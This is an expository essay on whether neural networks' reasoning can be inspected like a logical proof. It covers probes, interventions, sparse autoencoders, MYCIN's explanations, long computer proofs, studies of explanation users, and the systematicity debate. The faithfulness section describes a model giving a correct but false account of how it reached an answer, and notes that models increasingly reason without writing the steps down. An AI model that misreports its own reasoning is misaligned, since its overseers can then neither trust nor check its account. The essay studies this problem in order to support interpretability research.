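# Can neural networks show multi-step reasoning as openly as a logical proof?

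## What would it take to inspect a machine's reasoning?

A logical proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either assumed as a premise or follows from earlier statements by a stated rule. Anyone who knows the rules, or a simple computer program, can check a proof line by line. An artificial neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, reaches its answers by multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. Networks now solve problems that take people many steps of reasoning, but the arrays do not explicitly list statements or rules. Since the 1980s, philosophers and AI researchers have disagreed about whether the network still contains the steps in a form that an outsider could find and read.

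Inspecting a machine's reasoning looked easy in an older tradition of AI, whose programs store sentences and apply explicit rules to them. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, had a component for explaining its advice, and such a system can show its user the rule it ran. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, contrasts these programs with modern language models, whose computation is highly nonlinear. Roughly, this means that the effect of any one number depends on the values of many others.

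### A proof with two steps

Suppose a factory has a tank with a valve and an alarm. A proof that the alarm sounds takes five lines.

1. If the valve is open, the tank drains. (premise)
2. If the tank drains, the alarm sounds. (premise)
3. The valve is open. (premise)
4. The tank drains. (from 1 and 3, by modus ponens)
5. The alarm sounds. (from 2 and 4, by modus ponens)

Modus ponens is the rule that derives B from "if A, then B" and A. The proof applies it twice, so it has two inference steps. Line 4, "the tank drains", is an intermediate conclusion because it is not a premise and line 5 depends on it. Without line 4, modus ponens cannot yield the conclusion about the alarm.

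A program with no information about valves or tanks can check both steps of this proof, because the rule depends only on the form of the sentences. The program cannot confirm the premises, but a reader who doubts that the alarm will sound can see which lines to dispute.

The same premises allow a different proof. Lines 1 and 2 together yield "if the valve is open, the alarm sounds", and applying modus ponens to this and line 3 gives "the alarm sounds". This proof never states "the tank drains" as a separate line. Both proofs are valid and reach the same conclusion, so a correct answer does not show which one a system followed, or whether it followed either.

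### How a network computes

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. For a given input, each unit has a number called its activation. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly one unit affects another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the arithmetic. An activation of 1 passing over a connection with a weight of 0.02 contributes 0.02 to the receiving unit. That unit adds up its contributions and applies an activation function to the total. If the function is a threshold at 0.65, a total of 0.7 gives the unit an activation of 1, and a total of 0.2 gives it an activation of 0.

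Units like these can do logic. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that three of them are enough to compute "and": two input units stand for two statements, and the output unit has a threshold so high that it comes on only when both inputs are on. A simpler network can represent the valve example. Its three units stand for "the valve is open", "the tank drains" and "the alarm sounds", and are connected in that order with weights of 1 and thresholds of 0.65. Switching on the valve unit turns on the other two in turn. This toy network is about as easy to read as the proof, and its middle unit is the intermediate conclusion. But the network stores the two if-then premises as connections between units rather than as statements.

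The toy network is readable because its builder decided what each unit stands for. Nobody does that for a network of useful size. Even a network with just 100 input units and 100 output units, each input joined to each output, has 10,000 weights. Engineers instead arrange the units in layers, with "hidden" layers between input and output, and start from random weights. A training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly after each example to bring the output closer to the desired one, without assigning meanings to the hidden units.

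What it tends to produce is distributed representation, in which information is spread over many units and each unit also carries other information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* illustrates this with NETtalk, a network of 1987 that learned to pronounce English text. NETtalk came to treat vowels and consonants differently, yet it had no vowel unit and no consonant unit. It had two characteristic patterns, each of which ran across all the hidden units. (Whether such patterns could ever do the work of sentences was the main quarrel between "connectionists", who modelled the mind on networks, and "classicists", who modelled it on symbol-processing programs.)

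### What a language model adds

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes how well the earlier tokens match, and brings in information from them in proportion. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to what is already there, so that for every token

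state after a layer = state before it + what attention adds + what the perceptron adds.

Researchers call this running state the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

Give such a model the three valve premises, ask whether the alarm sounds, and a good one will put nearly all the probability on "yes". Within one pass, a later layer can use only what earlier layers have written. So if the model derives "the tank drains" before it outputs that single word, the derivation has to happen somewhere between the bottom of the stack and the top. (A model may also write intermediate text before its answer, a chain of thought, which then becomes part of its own input.)

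An engineer can print every number in the stack, but none of them is labeled. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the computation but "opaque to a human reader". Looking at units one at a time also seemed hopeless for years, because many of them respond to things with no obvious connection. The most famous case, revisited in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts to encode than units packs several concepts into the same units.

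Cammarata now thinks that this explanation was mostly wrong, and recent measurements partly support him. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most units they studied in a 35-billion-parameter language model have a single role, or one role that matters far more than the rest. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One of their units promotes the word "John" both for the Gospel writer and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool.

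So units may well be less tangled than researchers supposed, but that would still not give us line 4 of the proof. A proof consists of statements, and "John" is only a word. A model could have one readable unit for tanks and another for draining, both active while it processes the sentence "the tank does not drain", so seeing them active would not tell us whether the model represents the tank as draining. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes finding the concept *cat* in a network from finding the statement *the cat sat on the mat*.

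### Process and justification

Asking a model to write out a proof may not reveal how it reached its answer. A capable model will write a proof for the valve problem, and the proof will almost certainly be correct. But a correct proof is a justification, an argument showing that the answer follows, and it need not describe the process, the steps that produced the answer. For example, a model might output "yes" because most stories that mention an alarm go on to have the alarm sound, and then, on request, produce the five lines above. Those lines would be a correct proof but a false account of why the model output "yes".

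Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu warns against confusing faithfulness with "ground-truth argumentation for solving the task at hand". Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), also distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They worry about a judge who receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how the computer made the prediction. Without an explanation, the judge might stay cautious.

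Faithfulness is also hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the reasoning process directly. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Models also depend less on writing their reasoning down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than its predecessors at solving problems without putting the reasoning into its written text. An outsider would have to find any unwritten steps in the model's activations.

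### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For the valve case, researchers would write many short stories, label each one according to whether the tank drains, record the activations at some layer, and train the classifier to predict the label from them. Probes can also detect whether a whole statement is true. Chalmers describes a 2021 study in which Belinda Li and colleagues trained probes on a network that processed text about a miniature world. They could recover from its activations whether statements such as "the key is in the chest" were true.

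A high score doesn't prove that the network represents the property or uses it. If the tank drains in exactly those stories where the valve is open, a probe for draining may be detecting the valve instead, so the researcher needs stories in which the tank drains through a leak, or in which the valve is open but the tank doesn't drain. Even a well-designed probe detects only a correlation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the network may not use the information at all. Yonatan Belinkov notes another limit in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), which is that the researcher has to choose the property in advance. A probe therefore won't find a step that nobody thought to look for.

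To learn what a network uses, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights that tests what the output depends on. A common form is to run a model on two prompts and copy some activations from one run into the other. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If activations from the Italian run change the answer to the French prompt from "Paris" to "Rome", they carry something that contributes to the difference between the two answers. The experiment gives no information about whatever the two runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

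A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that splits activations into many rarely active features. It is itself a network with two layers, and it rewrites each pattern of activations as a combination of a few entries from a list much longer than the number of units. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the original pattern, ĥ the reconstruction and z the strengths of the dictionary entries. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets how much that counts. The hope is that each entry will stand for one recognisable thing even where single units do not. Researchers need not name the features beforehand, which is an advantage over probes, but they do have to interpret them afterwards, and the rewriting loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023. With activations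 rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### Three tests

Three properties make a proof open to inspection, and we can test a network for each of them.

One test is whether the network has a separate state for each statement. On paper, one can cross out "the tank drains" and leave "the valve is open" untouched. A network passes if researchers can find the state for "the tank drains" and switch it off without disturbing "the valve is open" or a hundred unrelated statements. The hand-wired toy passes trivially. It is unclear whether a trained network with distributed representation would pass, because the same units and weights serve many statements. Probes alone cannot settle this, since a probe can succeed on a pattern that researchers cannot remove without damaging the network's handling of other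 statements.

*Can the steps be traced in causal order?* A network might have a clear state for "the tank drains" that plays no part in its answer. To pass this test, the state has to arise after the one for the valve and before the one for the alarm, and interventions have to confirm the dependence. Changing the tank state to "not draining" should change the answer about the alarm. Changing the valve state while holding the tank state fixed should not; if it does, the valve state is affecting the answer by a route that bypasses the tank state. This test is stricter than asking for a program that explains the network's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion by Roth (2005) that a program may provide such an explanation even if no one can pick out the program's steps as they occur in time. That explanation could be useful, but it would not pass this test.

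*Is there one reading that does not depend on the interpreter's choices?* Two people who check the valve proof will agree on what line 4 is, but people interpreting a network often disagree about what its parts mean. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an early transformer, in which people gave very different meanings to the same direction in its activations depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Tigges and colleagues concede that whether a unit has one meaning or several can depend on what an interpreter counts as a single concept. Even a successful reading does not exclude others. Barez and colleagues point out that a pattern which steers a model towards refusing requests may be only one of several that represent refusal.

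Some of this freedom is harmless, such as calling the tank a vessel or writing the interpretation in German. It becomes a problem when two readings fit the same measurements but attribute different steps to the network. In one reading, the network might go from the valve to the draining tank and then to the alarm, while in the other it goes directly from the valve to the alarm. Further interventions might show which reading is right. If none could, it would be hard to say what an inspector of the network's reasoning was supposed to find.

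## How transparent are logic-based models?

A program written in logic seems to avoid these difficulties, because its builder decides at the start what each sentence means. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed that programmers write down what a system needs to know in a formal language and leave a general-purpose algorithm to work out what to do. Belle writes in *On the relevance of logic for AI* that the main advantage is that outside observers can scrutinise and understand the representation, and can improve the system's behaviour "by making statements to it". If the factory installs a second drain, an engineer adds a sentence about it. A user can also type that sentence into a language model's prompt, but nobody can then look up where the model represents that information.

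### What the defenders claim

The philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord has defended logic-based modeling for more than three decades. His handbook chapter *Declarative/Logic-Based Cognitive Modeling* (2008) describes attempts to simulate all or large parts of human cognition "on the basis of logic alone", including the wrong answers people give to reasoning puzzles. *Logic-Based Modeling of Cognition* (2023), a later chapter with Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Michael Giancola, adds logics that directly model states such as believing and knowing. It also covers defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion.

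Logic-based models rest on a logical system, which *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) defines as a formal language, a set of inference schemata and a semantics that fixes what the formulas mean. Modus ponens is one schema. Others cover analogy or generalisation from examples, where the conclusion is only likely. Every inference must fit one of the schemata, so the route from data to conclusion is a proof or a formal argument.

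In *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (2024), Bringsjord and colleagues apply logic-based reasoning to machines that act, such as robots. Every output of their systems results from a proof or formal argument that the program finds automatically. People can inspect these arguments, and other programs can check them. They contrast these systems with Galactica, a "logic-less" language model from 2022 that wrote scientific papers with invented references. Checkable arguments would only partly help with that problem, because a logic program with a fictitious study among its premises will derive conclusions from it without making a faulty step.

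On this view, neural networks lack knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, also by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, holds that formalisms other than logical systems "fail to include knowledge in the normal sense". In the normal sense, what someone knows is a declarative statement. *Learning Ex Nihilo* sets a stricter standard, under which an agent knows something only if it is true and the agent both believes it and has "cogent, expressible, surveyable justification" for it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu conclude that most of what AI researchers call learning, including deep learning, is not learning.

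Statements can be absent from one level of description and present at another. Bringsjord's own provers work with statements, but they run on computer chips, which can be described in terms of voltages without mentioning statements. Similarly, the mathematics of networks describes only weights and activations, but a trained network might still have statements at another level. Whether it does is an empirical question that the definition of a network can't settle.

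### The clash as a mirage

Bringsjord once thought that the two camps had little to fight about, concluding in *Is the connectionist-logicist clash one of AI's wonderful red herrings?* (1991) that a careful adjudication of the dispute "seems to disclose that it is a mirage". A companion paper, *In Defense of Hyper-Logicist AI* (Bringsjord and Zenzen, 1991), shows one way to reach such a conclusion. It starts from the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For every neural network there is a Turing machine that computes the same function, and vice versa. Every Turing machine, in turn, corresponds to a set of axioms in some symbol system. The paper concludes that "neural nets are just Turing machines" and that claims of a difference in kind are misguided.

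The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had objected that two systems can simulate each other and still have different functional properties. Bringsjord and Zenzen reply that if the network and the machine are the same mathematical object, they share all their properties.

Even if the equivalence holds, it does little for transparency. We can write out the three-unit valve network's calculation in logic: unit 1 has activation 1; the connection to unit 2 has weight 1; so unit 2 receives a total of 1; that exceeds 0.65; so unit 2 has activation 1. Each line is a premise or follows by a rule, and a program can check them all. Doing the same for a language model would give a valid proof, billions of lines long, that the model outputs "yes". But a proof helps an inspector only if its lines are about the subject the inspector cares about, and no line of this one would mention a valve or a tank.

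In a logic program, a line is about tanks mostly because of the names the programmer chose. The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then credited the programs with understanding. He suggested renaming such a part G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. If "the tank drains" is renamed in this way, the five-line proof remains valid, but a stranger can no longer tell what it means. So logic-based models meet the demand for a single reading better than networks do largely because their builders supply that reading.

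Bringsjord later argued in *The logicist manifesto* (2008) that logic-based AI should become a field of its own, "entirely divorced" from connectionism. By 2019, however, he and Govindarajulu were inviting machine-learning researchers to connect their systems to automated reasoners. Neither position contradicts the equivalence argument, which concerns what the two kinds of system can compute, not which kind is easier to inspect.

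### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, is the best-known test of whether explicit rules make good explanations. It identified bacteria and recommended antibiotics using several hundred if-then rules. One rule, in English, is that if the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one and tried to establish their conditions, through further rules or by asking the doctor.

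When MYCIN asked a question, such as whether the organism could grow without oxygen, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established, and the conclusion it would draw if the remaining conditions held. Typing WHY again displayed the rule one level higher, which depended on that conclusion. For a conclusion already drawn, the doctor could type HOW to list the rules that had produced it.

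MYCIN drew both answers from a record of the rules it had used, so they were faithful to its reasoning in a way that a network's written explanation may not be. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected experts to be more likely to accept a program that could explain its actions, but they did not require it to reason as a human expert does.

These traces were not quite proofs, because the rules carried degrees of certainty. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4, MYCIN combined them as

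0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

A doctor could follow the arithmetic easily enough, but the 0.6 was an expert's estimate, and the trace gave no grounds for it.

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, became concerned that its rules did not include their justifications. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he wrote an essay that April asking why one very simple rule was so difficult to understand. The rule was not to give young children the antibiotic tetracycline. A trace could show that MYCIN had rejected the drug because the patient was five, but not that tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently stain the teeth. A doctor who knows this might still give the drug to a child with a deadly infection and no alternative, while a student who knows only the rule has no basis for making an exception.

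Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, a report that became a journal article in 1983, criticized MYCIN's rules more generally for leaving out the facts that supported them and the strategy behind their order. One rule checked that the patient was an adult before it checked for alcoholism. The age check kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but on the screen it looked like any other medical criterion. Although the trace showed the steps explicitly and in the right order, a reader could have taken age to be part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

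A defender of logic can answer that the programmers wrote down too little. Clancey's later work supports this, since he built a successor, NEOMYCIN, that stated its diagnostic strategy in separate rules. But each reason for a rule depends on further reasons, and a program can't include them all. In the 1970s Clancey's group thought of such additions as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help a later reader see why someone wrote the rule but do not prove it correct.

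### Proofs that nobody can read

MYCIN's traces were short, but in 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to produce a proof of about 200 terabytes. It settles whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c²) has a single colour. The computer found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824, and the proof shows that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

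To show this, they gave each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue. Each triple then yields two conditions. For 3, 4 and 5 they are

(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

which rule out all blue and all red. There are more than 10^2,300 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, so trying them one by one was out of the question. The program split the problem into about a million cases and, within each case, kept deriving new conditions from old ones until it reached a contradiction. The run took about two days on 800 processors.

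A computer can check every step of the proof, and other researchers later confirmed the result with a formally verified checker. But a person reading 25 characters a second without sleep would need roughly 250,000 years to finish the file, and even then might not find a reason why 7,825 is the limit.

Philosophers were already arguing in the 1970s about computer proofs too long for a person to check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used over a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map. Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 that a proof should be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it as a whole. He imagined Martian mathematicians with a revered colleague called Simon, whose proofs become too long for anyone else to check, so the others start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko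 thought that trusting the computer was similar in form, although we have better grounds for it. He concluded that accepting the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by proof.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability concerns how we find out that something is a proof, so a proof that grows too long for us to survey is still a proof. This seems right about proofs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to inspect a machine's reasoning. Each step of a proof is checkable by definition, but the whole may still be too much for anyone to take in.

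The example is awkward for Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's account of knowledge, which requires a surveyable justification. If "surveyable" means that a human can go through it, their account implies that nobody knows the answer to the triples problem, which is hard to believe. If a successful machine check is enough, the billion-line arithmetic proof about the language model is surveyable too.

### The search behind the proof

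Short proofs have a different drawback. They don't show how the prover found them. In 1996, William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The printed proof has fewer than twenty lines, but they are numbered as high as 17,666 because EQP numbered the equations it kept during a search of about eight days. The proof leaves out nearly all of those equations because they weren't needed, and it doesn't show what the program tried first, why it set some equations aside, or how close it came to missing the answer.

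A proof doesn't show how the program found it. That doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether the conjecture is true, but it matters to an engineer who has to predict whether the program will solve the next problem or find out why it failed on the last one. When a language model proposes the steps of a machine-checked proof, the missing information includes everything that happened inside the network.

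So even in a purely symbolic system, a proof is mainly a justification. It describes how the program reached its conclusion only to the extent that the program built the proof as it worked. MYCIN's trace comes close to such a description, as does the triples proof, which is long partly because it records the conditions the solver derived while eliminating cases.

### Long rule lists

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, extended the complaint about length to rules in general. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he proposed that a model is transparent in the strongest sense if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. By that standard, a model's type matters less than its size. A person can work through a network of ten units by hand, but not a list of 50,000 rules. Lipton concluded that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision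 trees could be less transparent than a fairly compact network.

One reply, which Lipton partly anticipated, is that a large model need not use all its parts to produce an answer. In a balanced decision tree with a million endpoints, about 20 yes-or-no questions lead to any one of them. A person can follow that path in a minute and dispute any question on it, whereas an ordinary network uses nearly every weight for every answer. This is a good reply for someone who wants to understand a single decision, but a weaker one for someone who wants to know what the system will do in general.

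Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who works on interpretable models, favours short lists of rules. Her 2019 paper against explaining "black box" models discusses a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. The list uses only age, sex and number of previous offences, and it was about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that American courts use. Lipton's objection does not apply where such a list exists, but nobody has found one for conversation or translation.

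A third reply is that an engineer can search even a huge rule base, for example by pulling up every rule that mentions tetracycline, and there is no comparable way to search a table of weights. In practice, though, the rules interact, so reading a rule is much easier than telling what changing it would do. This was a problem for XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to configure its machines. XCON had more than 6,000 rules by 1987, about half of them changed every year, and keeping the system maintainable became a research project of its own.

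### Do proofs and traces help their readers?

In *Argument-based inductive logics*, Bringsjord and colleagues use the Monty Hall problem as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door among the other two and offers a switch. Switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong, which happens two times in three, but most people think switching makes no difference. A machine that only outputs "switch" is of little use to them. If it also supplies a verified argument, Bringsjord and colleagues predict, "the human will be enlightened".

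Explicit reasoning sometimes fails to convince people. The mathematician Andrew Vázsonyi recalled showing the solution to the Monty Hall problem to Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. A decision tree didn't convince Erdős. He accepted the answer only after a computer simulation, and was still annoyed that he couldn't see why it was right.

Short traces have done better in controlled studies. Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a simple rule-following system at work and then tested how well they understood it. For each output, some participants also saw an automatically generated explanation of why the system had produced it, which consisted of the conditions the system had applied. These participants understood the system better and trusted it more than those who saw no explanation.

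In an experiment by Richard Ye and Paul Johnson (1995), twenty practising auditors judged the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of the rules, a justification of the grounds behind them, and an account of the overall strategy. Justifications did most to change the auditors' minds, as Clancey would have expected. But the study measured whether the auditors accepted the conclusions, and people can accept a bad conclusion because the reasons given for it sound good.

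Isaac Lage and colleagues (2019) tested longer sets of rules in several online experiments, each with 150 people. Participants had to predict what a set of if-then rules would recommend, verify a recommendation, or work out whether a changed input would alter it. More complex rules slowed people down but had little effect on their accuracy. The largest delays came from rules that defined a new term in one line and used it in another. Participants even took longer when such a term had its own line than when its conditions were written into the other rules. An intermediate conclusion such as "the tank drains" is a line of this kind, so it gives an inspector something to dispute but takes some extra time to read.

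Few researchers have tested formal proofs on readers. Christian Alrabbaa and colleagues (2022) ran a series of studies with proofs from automated reasoners, varying their length and whether they appeared as text or as a tree. Most participants preferred short, tree-shaped proofs, but the format made no measurable difference to how well they understood the proofs. Bringsjord's own group seems to think formal proofs need some explaining, since the publication list of his laboratory, the RAIR Lab (2022), includes a paper by Giancola and Bringsjord on turning proofs in modal logic into natural-language explanations.

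The most worrying result comes from a very simple model, not a logic-based one. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a computer model. Those who could see its workings, a sum with as few as two terms, were better at predicting its output. But when the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they were less likely to correct it than people who saw only the model's price. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment.

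## Can a network represent a statement with parts?

Rules of inference work on the parts of statements. In the proof about the factory, modus ponens yields "the tank drains" because "the valve is open" occurs twice, once as its own line and once inside "if the valve is open, the tank drains". A program can check the step just by matching the two occurrences. The three-unit toy network contains no such match, because neither its valve unit nor its tank unit occurs inside anything else.

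The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn based the best-known argument against connectionism on this contrast, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They were writing about the human mind, but if they are right that network states have no parts, someone inspecting a network who finds the state for "John loves Mary" will not find a part of it that represents John.

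### The argument of 1988

1. Rules of inference apply to statements because of their structure.
2. A classical symbol for a complex statement contains the symbols for its parts, so a machine can apply rules to it.
3. The states of a network stand only in relations of cause and effect. None contains another.
4. Human thought is systematic: the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think others built from the same parts.
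5. Only symbols with parts explain why thought is systematic.
6. So a network either fails to account for thought or succeeds by implementing a symbol system, which then does the explaining.

When a classical machine writes "A and B" on its tape, it also writes "A". A single instruction, "when something of the form P and Q appears, write P", works for P and Q of any length. The sample network in the paper has a unit labelled "A and B" with a connection to a unit labelled "A". Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way with the labels erased. A logic program also survives renaming, as McDermott's G0034 shows, but only if the new name replaces the old one everywhere. Renaming "the tank drains" in only one line of the proof makes the next step fail.

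A statement spread over many units does not necessarily have parts, because the individual units may mean nothing. Even if they do have meanings, and "John loves Mary" is the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Keeping track of who fills which role is known as the binding problem. Extra units for combinations such as "agent of loving Mary" would remove the ambiguity, but the network would soon need about as many units as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

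Systematicity means that some abilities come together. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", though someone who has only memorized phrases might not. Likewise, anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". If every statement has its own unit, a network could easily have one ability in each pair without the other. An inspector would also have to check each inference separately if each had its own connection, whereas checking a single mechanism that carries out all inferences of the same form would cover them all.

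Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that one can build a Turing machine out of network units, so they did not deny that networks can reason. They concluded that connectionism might describe the hardware on which a symbol system runs. Such a network would contain the lines of a proof somewhere, which would help anyone inspecting its reasoning.

### Where the argument fails

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. If no network state has parts, then neither do the states of a network that implements a Turing machine, yet everyone agrees that such a network can represent structured statements. Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who proves that life cannot arise on any planet and, when reminded of the Earth, says her proof holds for all the others. Chalmers thinks they started from networks with one unit per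 concept and wrongly assumed that patterns over many units work in the same way.

The philosopher Eric Lormand supports their conclusion that people think in sentence-like symbols, but in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) he agrees that this step fails. He grants that if every thought has its own group of units, a network could have one group and lack another. But two thoughts can also be different patterns over the same units. A network that can produce one pattern then already has the hardware for the other, and Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason why it could not be set up to produce both.

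Kenneth Aizawa, Robert Matthews and Robert Hadley challenge the claim that only symbols with parts explain systematicity. They note that classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fodor and Pylyshyn complain that connectionism allows for minds that simplify only premises "acquired on Tuesdays". A programmer could put the same restriction into a logic program by adding one condition to a rule, though anyone who read the rule would see the condition.

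The binding problem remains. Any network that reasons about who did what to whom must somehow distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", and anyone inspecting the network has to find out how it does so.

### A statement in four numbers

NETtalk, the pronunciation network, kept seven letters apart by giving each position its own pool of units. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a general solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). In his scheme, roles, like the fillers that occupy them, are patterns that can share all their units. The scheme binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. It represents a whole structure by adding up the results for all its filler-role pairs.

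We can represent "John loves Mary", leaving out the verb for now, with the fillers John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1) and the roles agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6). Binding a filler to its role gives four products, one for each of four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mary as patient | 2.4 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
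| The statement | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

As a matrix, the statement has the rows (3, −1) and (2, 1). Every entry mixes the two names. To find out who the agent is, multiply the matrix by the agent pattern:

3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 1

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

The result is (1, 2), the pattern for John. Multiplying by the patient pattern returns (3, 1), the pattern for Mary. This recovers each name exactly because the two role patterns are at right angles (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0), so multiplying by the agent pattern cancels Mary's contribution. "Mary loves John" gives a different matrix, with rows (2.6, 1.8) and (2.2, −0.4).

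The verb needs its own role, but patterns of two numbers allow only two roles at right angles. If we add a verb role of (1, 0) anyway and let "loves" be (1, 1), the agent comes out as (1.6, 2.6), which is neither John nor Mary. Roles of three numbers would solve this, but the network would need six units instead of four. Smolensky shows that recovery is exact as long as the structure stays within the network's capacity, and that the representation deteriorates gradually beyond it. Nested statements require many more units, because putting one statement inside another means multiplying again.

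Inspecting these units one at a time would reveal very little. Switching off unit 1 damages both names, changing the agent to (−0.8, 2) and the patient to (0.6, 1). But subtracting the whole first row of the table removes John and leaves Mary intact. An inspector can therefore separate the parts, provided they know the patterns for the fillers and roles.

Without that knowledge, the four numbers are ambiguous. The same matrix is also the sum of a filler (3, 2) in the role (1, 0) and a filler (−1, 1) in the role (0, 1). The four numbers alone don't determine whether the fillers are John and Mary or these other two vectors, so the inspector has to look at how the rest of the network uses the matrix.

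### Can a recovered part be a cause?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin criticized Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991). Writing "John loves Mary" puts the word "John" on the page, where it can affect what happens next. Activating Smolensky's four units does not produce the pattern (1, 2) anywhere. The pattern appears only when someone does the multiplication. According to Fodor and McLaughlin, the absent pattern therefore cannot cause anything, and all the effects come from the four activations.

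But suppose we connect a fifth unit to units 1 and 2, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8. When John is the agent, it receives a total of 1, the first number of his pattern, whoever the patient is. When Mary is the agent, it receives 3. The fifth unit therefore depends on who the agent is and not on who the patient is, which is what an intervention would test. So the agent seems to make a causal difference here, even though its pattern has no units to itself.

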